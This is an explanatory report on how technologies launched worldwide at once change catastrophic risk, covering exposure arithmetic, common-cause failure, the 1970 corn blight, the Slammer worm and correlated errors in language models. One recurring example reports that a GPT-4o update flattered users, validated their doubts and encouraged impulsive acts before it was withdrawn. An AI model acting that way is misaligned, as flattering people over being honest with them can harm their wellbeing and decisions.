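# Technologies launched worldwide at once: how they change catastrophic risk, and what monitoring and emergency response can do

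## What a worldwide launch is and how a fault in it spreads

A simultaneous launch makes a technology available to most of its eventual users before anyone can learn from the first users' experience. Until recently, almost nothing spread this way. The car, a nineteenth-century invention, took about four decades to reach countries around the world, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Cars needed roads, filling stations and mechanics, which each country had to supply for itself. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had users in virtually every country within days because it ran over the existing internet.

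Economists call the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The lag was about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 for those from after 2000. Individual technologies vary far more. Fink and colleagues' *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (2026) puts the lag at 117 years for steamships and two for 4G mobile networks. Some new technologies are still slow. WIPO reports that a genetically modified crop takes about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders must adapt it to local soil, climate and pests. In general, a technology can launch worldwide at once only if every country already has what it depends on.

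A technology can be available almost everywhere before most people use it. About one person in six used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft figures in The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company counted 1.2 billion across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The original chatbot therefore took years to build its audience, even though nearly anyone could have tried it in the first week. An update to the chatbot is a clearer example of a worldwide launch, because within days it can change what hundreds of millions of existing users get.

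When technologies spread slowly, people with more expertise or more appetite for risk took them up first, as Fink and colleagues describe, and cautious people waited until they could see how the others had fared. Nobody planned this order, but a staged launch deliberately creates a similar one by expanding use in steps, each conditional on what the previous step showed. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets out a version for software. At each step, engineers estimate the chance that a new feature is doing more than a chosen amount of damage. They then increase the share of users who have it only as far as that chance stays under a limit, and never above half.

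Making each step of a rollout depend on the results of the last matters as much as going slowly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue for slow rollouts because severe flaws often take years to surface, and their examples include lead, asbestos and CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that thinned the ozone layer). Those three did spread slowly, over decades, but they still reached enormous numbers of people because nobody had set that condition. The examples therefore support a slow rollout only if somebody is checking for harm along the way and is able to stop it.

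### Disruption, catastrophe and extinction

A worldwide fault may still be fairly mild. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This was at most a global disruption, meaning a failure that people in many countries feel at once and that ordinary institutions can absorb and repair.

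A global catastrophe is much larger. In a 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Researchers have proposed different numerical thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, today about 800 million people. Because these death tolls differ eighty-fold, it is probably more practical to use Congress's wording and ask whether an event has set civilisation back worldwide.

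Extinction means that no humans are left, which is much harder to bring about than a lesser disaster. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are bad enough to justify large efforts at prevention, but that it remains unclear how plausible any of them is as a cause of extinction. The case for caution about a launch therefore doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. Societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, but they can't if the error kills everyone.

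### How a disaster starts, grows and reaches everyone

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the process leading to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. In the origin stage, something starts to do damage, and the defence is prevention. In the scaling stage, the damage grows from a local or moderate size to a global one, and the defence is response, in which people notice the damage and act. In the endgame, a global catastrophe either reaches everyone or leaves survivors who cannot recover, and the defence is resilience, which depends on people who live far apart, store food or have little contact with the rest of the world.

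An epidemic shows the stages most clearly. It starts with a few infections, which good hygiene or laboratory safety might have prevented. It then grows through many rounds of transmission. Health workers can stop the spread at any round, though it is easier the earlier they start. To cause human extinction, the disease would also have to reach submarine crews and isolated islanders.

The chance p that a given risk causes extinction is then a product:

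p = c · g · e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe of some size, g the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that money should go to whichever factor is easiest to halve and, if the budget is large, to all of them. They warn that a factor close to 1 tends to be hard to change.

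A simultaneous launch mainly affects g. In the paper's scheme, a risk is "cascading" if it grows in many moderate steps, like an epidemic. It has "leverage" if it grows in a few huge steps, and the usual example is nuclear war. A risk is "large" if its effects are already large when anyone could first respond. The standard example is an asteroid strike, which has no smaller version to fight first. A faulty technology that most of its users already have is close to this case, because it has finished spreading by the time the first person is visibly hurt. Defenders therefore lose most of the stage in which they normally act.

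Suppose, for illustration, that a fault has a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe, and that responders have a 5% chance of failing to contain it if the technology spreads gradually. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 1 in 2,000. If a simultaneous launch raises the 5% to 50%, the chance becomes 1 in 200, even though the technology itself is no more dangerous. The true effect may be larger because c and e can rise too. A simultaneous launch leaves no early users to learn from before the wide release, and fewer untouched people after it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between the layers.

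A worldwide launch differs from an asteroid strike in two ways. First, people can be exposed to a fault before it harms them. If the harm builds up over months of use, the damage still has a scaling stage after the technology has spread, and people can still interrupt it. Second, somebody chose how fast the technology would spread. The paper calls a harm "latent" when very many people cause it without knowing, as with asbestos, and a fault in a mass technology fits that description. Preventing a latent harm usually means changing the behaviour of millions of people, but a single company may control the decision to release a technology everywhere, so changing its release plan may be enough.

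Against a staged launch of the same technology, a simultaneous one changes four things:

1. More people have already used the technology by the time anyone can react to the first harm.
2. The copies fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure: many copies or users fail for one shared reason.
3. The comparison group disappears, that is, the people or places without exposure against whom investigators could measure harm in everybody else.
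4. The unexposed reserve disappears as well, meaning the people, places, stocks or older methods that the technology has not touched and from which recovery could start.

All four are matters of degree. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at 60.8% in August 2026. The other four in ten could serve as a comparison group, but they chose not to use it, and people who make that choice differ from users in other ways. The software method that stops at half of all users avoids this problem if engineers pick that half at random.

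*No Place to Hide?*, a survey of research on nuclear war, pandemics, eruptions, large cyberattacks and other threats, found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food helped most often. Geographic isolation may protect less against a faulty product, since an island with an internet connection can still download it.

### From exposure to recovery

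Six steps lead from the first use of a harmful technology to the repair of what it did.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A person or system starts to use the technology or comes into contact with it |
| Latency | Time passes between that exposure and the first visible harm |
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm and traces it to the technology |
| Decision | Those in control of the technology resolve to stop it |
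| Halt | They carry the decision out, and new exposure ends |
| Recovery | People restore what the technology damaged |

Detection, decision and halt together make up the response time, which runs from the first visible harm to the end of new exposure. Latency is the period before that, when the technology has caused harm that nobody can see yet. Emergency teams cannot shorten latency by working faster, though better tests may pick up signs of harm that would otherwise stay invisible. If a product reaches everyone in a month but takes ten years to make anyone ill, the whole population is carrying the harm before the first patient sees a doctor. Even a perfect response on that day would protect only people who have not yet started using the product.

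Gradual visible harm is easy to confuse with latent harm because both take years to reach their worst, but people can see gradual visible harm from early on. The two differ in their intervention window, the time between when someone could first recognise a harm and when nobody can undo it. A response helps people already exposed only if it takes effect within this window. Gradual visible harm tends to leave a long window, while latent harm may leave none if the damage is already permanent when it first shows.

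In the GPT-4o case, nearly every delay was short. The flattery was visible in the conversations themselves, and the withdrawal began three days after the release. Recovery is harder to date, because restoring an earlier model does not help a person who has already acted on bad encouragement. OpenAI's concerns included mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

### What a fast launch offers

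Delay also harms people. Fink and colleagues note that some life-saving technologies took decades to spread around the world, and people died in the meantime who could have been saved. Most products are safe, and each stage of a safe product's staged launch makes some people wait for it, with no benefit except confirming that it is safe.

Staging a launch also raises a question of fairness, because some people have to wait. WIPO estimates that advanced economies used to adopt technologies 20 to 80 years ahead of the global average, and staging can bring back delays of that kind. One specialist surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) objected to staged releases of AI models for this reason. But a worldwide launch removes only part of the delay. According to the Microsoft data reported by The Decoder, 24.7% of people in developed countries used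 generative AI at the end of 2025, compared with 14.1% elsewhere, and the gap had widened over six months.

Other experts in the same survey doubted how much the early stages reveal. Some harms appear only with very many users or very varied ones, and a malicious user can wait for the full release, so a first stage without problems might falsely reassure people. Several respondents still valued stages for giving time to adapt safeguards, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) also counts time to build laws and technical remedies among the benefits of going slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for proof may leave society unprotected.

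The best argument for a fast channel is probably that it can also deliver repairs. OpenAI could start replacing a faulty model for its users after three days because it ran the model on its own systems, and no maker of cars or insulation can do that. The advantage lasts only as long as the maker controls the copies. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

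## Estimating how many people are exposed before anyone can react

The number of people exposed to a fault is the number the technology has reached by the time it is stopped. Stopping it takes the latency plus the response time, counted from the first use.

Suppose Launch A reaches 1 billion people on its first day, while Launch B starts with 1 million and doubles every week until it reaches 1 billion, which takes about ten weeks. If latency plus response time is four weeks, A has exposed 1 billion people when the halt takes effect and B has exposed 16 million. If it is a year, both have exposed 1 billion.

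For any launch that grows by steady doubling, the calculation is

N = N₀ · 2^(T/d), up to a maximum of K

Here N is the number of people exposed, N₀ the number of users on the first day, T latency plus response time, d the doubling time, and K the number of people the launch will eventually reach. Because T is in the exponent, small delays expose many more people. If Launch B is halted after five weeks instead of four, it will have exposed 32 million people instead of 16 million.

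Responders can shorten only the part of T that comes after the first harm appears. If latency accounts for three of the four weeks, 8 million people already use Launch B's product by then, and even an instant response could not bring the number below that. In Launch A, a faster response doesn't reduce the number of people exposed, but it does shorten the time each person spends using a faulty product, which is important if the harm builds up with use. Even when T is a year, total exposure time is about a sixth lower in Launch B, because its users started about nine weeks later on average.

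### How long each step has to last

The makers of Launch B learn little from releasing it gradually, because with a T of four weeks they double the number of users four times before they can act on what happened to the first million. They can confine a fault to the group in which it first appears only if each step lasts longer than latency plus response time.

A hypothetical Launch C also takes ten weeks to reach everyone. It stays at 1 million users for five weeks, then at 32 million for another five, and then goes to 1 billion.

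| Latency plus response time | Exposed in Launch A | Exposed in Launch B | Exposed in Launch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 billion | 2 million | 1 million |
| 4 weeks | 1 billion | 16 million | 1 million |
| 8 weeks | 1 billion | 256 million | 32 million |
| 1 year | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

C is never worse than B on this measure, and it is much better for rare faults. Suppose a fault is too rare to show until 32 million people have the product, which happens in week five of both launches. When the halt takes effect four weeks later, B has 512 million users and C still has 32 million. However, if the product is safe, hundreds of millions of people get it a little later under C.

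None of this helps against a harm with a T of one year. To contain such a harm, C's makers would have to hold each step for more than a year. The same launch plan can therefore protect against quick harms but offer almost no protection against slow ones. Knowing that a rollout is "gradual" isn't enough to tell which harms it protects against, because that depends on how the length of its steps compares with T.

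### How fast technologies have really spread

For most of the past two centuries, a new technology would not have reached most countries within T, even if T was very long. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Suppose a harm took ten years to appear and governments needed another five to stop it. At that pace, they would have finished 30 years before the typical country adopted the technology. The telephone, with an average lag of 51 years in later estimates by Fink and colleagues, would have left even more time. The personal computer had a lag of 14 years and the internet six, so a 15-year delay would have been too long for both.

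The acceleration began before the internet. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, and that this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues do find a sharp break around 1990, with lags falling by about 0.9% for each later year of invention before then and by 5.7% afterwards. But the 5.7% figure is based on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data for these measure how many people live within reach of a signal. The two-year lag for 4G is therefore the time it took the network to arrive, and people may have taken much longer to start using it.

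Adoption lags also describe countries, not people, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. A country counts as having adopted the telephone when only a few of its inhabitants have one. User numbers are better for estimating exposure.

ChatGPT's user figures are among the best known. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to the notes on a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). The number therefore doubled three times in about two years, or once every eight months. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026. The published measure then changed. The billion active users that OpenAI announced in July 2026 included everyone who used its consumer and business products, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. The 1.2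 billion weekly users it gave in September are also a collective figure. A growth rate calculated from 900 million to 1.2 billion would therefore mix new users with people the old measure left out.

If the number of users doubles every eight months, a month of delay adds about 9% to it. This is fast for a consumer product, but slow enough that people can react.

Software that copies itself can spread far faster. Slammer was a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet, including a block of unused addresses. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000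 in all. The same researchers' first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the doubling time at 8.5 seconds.

Slammer spread quickly because it was small. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for each target to reply before sending its much larger program, and the number of machines it infected took 37 minutes to double.

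Whether a response is fast enough depends on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues regard as quick. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its packets were simple to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. But the blocking did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. Code Red, in its early growth, would have roughly tripled the number of infected machines within an hour.

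The formula overstates how fast Slammer spread. Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each would be a little over two minutes. The worm took longer because its copies soon clogged networks and kept hitting machines that other copies had already infected. Product adoption also slows as the people who have not yet tried the product become fewer or less interested. The usual result is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, so projecting an early doubling time far ahead will generally overstate exposure.

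### Being able to use something, using it and relying on it

The numbers of people who have access to a technology, use it and depend on it can differ by billions. The mobile industry's trade association, GSMA (2025), reported that 96% of the world's population lived in areas with mobile internet coverage, while 58% used mobile internet on their own device. That left 3.1 billion people who had coverage but did not use it. Neither percentage measures how many users would be in trouble if the service stopped for a day.

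Far more people could have used ChatGPT than did. By July 2025, more than two and a half years after its release, only about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI of any kind in the second quarter of 2026, according to Heute's *KI-Boom hält an, Österreich liegt weit über dem Schnitt*.

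Even the 18.8% figure is weak evidence of how much people depend on AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as someone who has used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates the share from data its own software collects, adjusted for each country. A single visit to any of 19 AI tools is enough, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who uses it all day at work.

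Dependence on a technology tends to grow after people adopt it. Six months after joining, ChatGPT's users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for about twice as many types of work, according to the OpenAI figures in TechRepublic. Part of this increase may only mean that casual users have left. But if the rest is real, the damage a failure would do can keep growing after the number of users has levelled off. Intensity of use also differs between countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies, once they have a technology, use it on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

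The right count depends on the danger. For misuse, it is availability, because one malicious user with access can hurt people who have never touched the technology. For bad advice or a toxic ingredient, it is adoption, preferably with some measure of how much each person uses. For an outage, it is dependence. Estimating an outage's effects from the number of registered users will probably overstate the immediate harm from a new product and understate it for an old one that hospitals or banks have come to rely on.

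### Mistakes that spoil the estimate

Counts of users often leave out the people whom a failure reaches through those users. Slammer infected only machines that ran certain Microsoft software, but it disrupted part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and it led airlines to cancel flights. Moore and colleagues explain that, in most cases, infected machines had filled the connection they shared with everything else at the same site. The count of 75,000 infected machines does not show how many people could not withdraw cash or board a plane. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other firms' websites, also affects people who may never have heard of the company.

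For AI, the number of people exposed indirectly could be large too. More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models, by the company's July count, and their customers may receive a faulty answer or decision without opening ChatGPT. Official user figures also omit some direct users. Microsoft's percentages exclude everyone under 15 or over 64, and the study behind the 10% figure covers only consumer plans, as OpenAI notes, so it can miss people who use the chatbot through their employer. An honest estimate would give the number of direct users as a minimum and list the groups that depend on them, even if nobody can reliably estimate the size of each group.

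An update can spread a fault much faster than the product gained its users, so it is also a mistake to treat the product's growth rate as the speed at which its faults will spread. ChatGPT built its audience over years, but the flattering GPT-4o update went straight to existing users, so the starting number in the formula is up to 500 million, with hardly any growth after that. This is an upper limit because not every weekly user will have opened ChatGPT in the few days before the update was withdrawn. In terms of the example, ChatGPT was Launch B and the update was Launch A. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' computers in 2024 also went straight to existing users.

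Outside companies can now also launch products to an existing user base. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to developers who want to offer new products directly to its 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of these products will attract only a small fraction of the users who have access to them. But a start-up with no customers no longer has to build an audience gradually, so its past growth is no guide to how many people it could reach in a week.

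Finally, people often base the calculation on a response time that nobody has measured. Getting it wrong can change the answer more than any error in the user numbers. If Launch B's makers assume a T of two weeks and it turns out to be five, they will expect 4 million people to be exposed, but the actual number will be 32 million.

OpenAI began to withdraw its GPT-4o update three days after release and wrote a week after release that users had an earlier version again. Latency and response time together therefore came to between three and seven days. The fault was easily visible and the company ran the model itself, so a week may be too short an estimate for a fault that shows only in medical records, or for one in a product that customers have installed themselves.

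Slammer was also easy to notice, because it flooded networks. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and stayed dormant on the infected machines. Defenders would then probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of those machines. The response time for a conspicuous failure is therefore best treated as a minimum for less noticeable ones.

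A company that has no measurements can start with the number of exposed people it would accept and calculate how soon a halt must take effect. For Launch B, a limit of 8 million people means the halt must take effect within three weeks of the first use. If a fault has a latency of two weeks, the company has one week to detect it, decide and stop, and it can rehearse those steps before the launch. If the latency could be three weeks or more, no response would be fast enough, and the company would have to expand more slowly.

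## Judging whether all copies would fail together

A faulty technology that everyone uses causes a global catastrophe only if it fails in most places at about the same time. If it fails in one country this year and another the next, the rest of the world can send help and learn from each failure.

Suppose 100 countries adopt a technology, and each has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 100 × 1%, or one a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that the technology fails in all 100 countries in the same year is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200. Even ten failures in one year would happen less than once in ten million years.

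Now suppose that all 100 countries rely on one part, and that only a fault in this part can cause a failure. The expected number of failures is still one a year, because each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 countries fail. The average therefore doesn't show how likely the countries are to fail together. A long record without failures is also weak evidence that they won't, because there is a 37% chance that the shared fault causes no failures for a century.

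### Why a small shared fraction dominates

Most technologies lie between these extremes. To calculate the risk for them, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. They split each copy's chance of failure, p, into a fraction β that comes from causes shared by all copies and a remainder that is independent. For n copies,

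P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If p is 1% and β is 5%, the chance that a shared cause makes every copy fail is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that the copies in 100 countries all fail independently is about 1 in 10^202. Practically all the risk of total failure therefore comes from the 5% of failures that have a shared cause.

Even with two copies, the shared part contributes 0.05% to the risk of total failure and the independent part only 0.009%. A third copy lowers the total from 0.059% to 0.050%, and further copies make almost no difference. But with three or more copies, halving β cuts the risk almost exactly in half.

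Engineers estimate β from records of past failures or from a checklist of how well the copies are separated. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between about 0.5% and 10% for equipment such as sensors and valves. But copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so β for a software fault can be close to 100% if its trigger reaches every copy.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits either every copy or none. Suppose instead that the shared cause is four times as likely, at 0.2% a year, but each country's copy has a 50% chance of escaping it. If each copy's total risk stays at 1%, any two copies fail together about as often as before. But the chance that all 100 fail drops from 1 in 2,000 to practically zero, and the shared cause makes about 50 copies fail when it occurs. So knowing how often pairs of copies fail together isn't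 enough to tell these two situations apart.

### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers learned about shared weaknesses from corn (maize). To make hybrid seed, a company crosses two lines of corn and must keep the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made that work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, which plants inherit from the mother, and plants with the Texas type produce no fertile pollen. Breeders discovered this type in the 1940s and bred it into more and more lines during the 1960s, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn contained it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. It spread slowly compared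 with a software launch, but nearly the whole crop still ended up with the same type of cytoplasm.

The many corn hybrids that farmers could choose from differed in their nuclear genes, not their cytoplasm, so the crop was less varied than it looked. In plants with Texas cytoplasm, the gene linked to sterility also caused susceptibility to a fungal toxin, according to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*. Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States until a new race of the fungus, race T, began to attack these plants.

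There had been warnings. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. In Wisconsin, researchers studying a different disease, yellow leaf blight, planted pairs of lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. Those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others resistant (UW–Madison Plant Pathology, *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual*, 2025). Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, noticed symptoms of the southern blight in the autumn of 1969, but the companies had already harvested the seed for 1970. In the spring of 1970, Hooker warned that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform", according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*.

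The blight spread through Florida, Georgia and other south-eastern states between late February and June 1970. Wind then carried spores north, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In July forecasters expected 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate was 71.7, or 14% lower. Drought caused part of the shortfall. Most other estimates of the loss are 15 or 16%, though Shike gives 25%. Pataky (2020) puts the damage at more than a billion dollars, the most a plant disease had ever done to an American row crop.

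The country lost about 15% of its corn, although at least 85% had the weakness. Bauer explains that an epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent fungus and suitable weather, and the weather varied. Drought held the blight back in the western Corn Belt, while some fields elsewhere lost nearly everything. The Texas cytoplasm was a shared cause that many fields escaped, as in the second version of the 100-country example. The share of copies with a weakness limits how much can fail together, and other conditions determine how close the loss comes to that limit.

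The recovery depended on seed without the Texas cytoplasm. In the summer of 1970 Terry Williams, a new researcher at the seed company Pioneer, supplied the family farm in Indiana with a hybrid that the company hadn't yet converted to that cytoplasm. According to Shike, the 15 acres stood out so much that farmers drove there to see what was different. For 1971 the industry had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half a crop, and some farmers had to plant grain saved from an earlier harvest. Seed companies went back to pulling tassels. Pataky reports that the solution took one cycle of seed production to put in place, and that two years after the epidemic the average yield was 10% higher than ever before.

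Bauer considers the weather the main reason the 1971 outbreak was mild, ahead of the extra resistant seed. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July held the fungus back. Even so, about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infections. If the summer had been warm and wet again, the country might have had another bad harvest before it had enough of the old seed.

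*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* presents the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful improvement, rejecting the usual story that breeders blundered. This is probably fair to the breeders, who didn't know about the weakness when they adopted the cytoplasm. But it also means screening for known weaknesses would not have been enough at that point. Keeping part of the crop different protects against weaknesses nobody has found yet. Scientists alarmed by the blight examined uniformity in other major crops in a 1972 report, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993).

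### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Computer-security researchers had long compared identical software to a field of identical plants, which a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modeled this idea mathematically and showed that relying on one algorithm can do harm even if the copies never all fail together.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would usually get the evaluator's first choice, who can be a better hire on average. They prove, under two conditions on how the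 rankings err, that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people if neither used it. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a second opinion adds little to a nearly perfect ranking.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against a quick analogy with farming and conclude that a shared algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. For example, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms employers use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit to the total loss in the hiring markets it covers. These arguments are much less reassuring about catastrophes, because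 the harm from a medicine that poisons patients isn't partly offset by a gain to others, as it is when an employer wrongly rejects one applicant and hires another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether a company that buys AI models from several suppliers can expect them to fail independently. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, called Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

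When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% for the models and 13% for random errors. Part of the difference may arise only because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

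Two models, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got no interview. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be error.

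Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

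n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The result for these three judges is 1.4. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company did, though the experiment doesn't show why.

Such averages can still understate the risk that everything fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with only about 2.1% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Voting among the models can't help on those 17 problems, because none of the models has the right answer. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail, as the two versions of the 100-country example illustrate.

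Some pairs of models do seem to fail independently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between older versions of Claude and Gemini when they forecast events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Two suppliers whose models fail independently on one kind of task may therefore fail together on another.

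These figures mostly show that models share weaknesses. They don't measure β for an AI catastrophe, because every model in a test gets the same question, whereas in daily use people ask different things at different times. Shared weaknesses could cause a simultaneous failure if an attacker or an unusual event put all the models in the same situation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested something like this in simulated financial markets with misleading information. Failures were more closely correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. Whether real markets would behave this way is still unknown.

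### A stricter rule for harms that can spread everywhere

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that society should treat harms of this kind as a separate category, not as larger versions of ordinary harms. A local harm has a natural limit, and people elsewhere can learn from it and help repair it. A harm that spreads through the whole system can end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a society can make up for its losses later, which is impossible after ruin.

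Small risks of ruin also add up. If each new technology carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 will cause it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing an action that might cause global ruin should have to show that it is almost certainly safe before it goes ahead. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread harm through the world's ecosystems, but not to nuclear power in general, because they think the harm from even a severe accident would be mostly local.

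One objection is that the rule would forbid too much. Almost any technology that reaches everyone has some conceivable path to disaster, and nobody can be nearly certain that there are no unknown paths. Applied strictly, the rule might have stopped the mobile phone. Taleb and colleagues reply that it covers only risks of global ruin, not everyday risks such as crossing the road. This answers the charge that the rule would forbid everything, but it doesn't settle who decides which suspicions are serious enough for the rule to apply.

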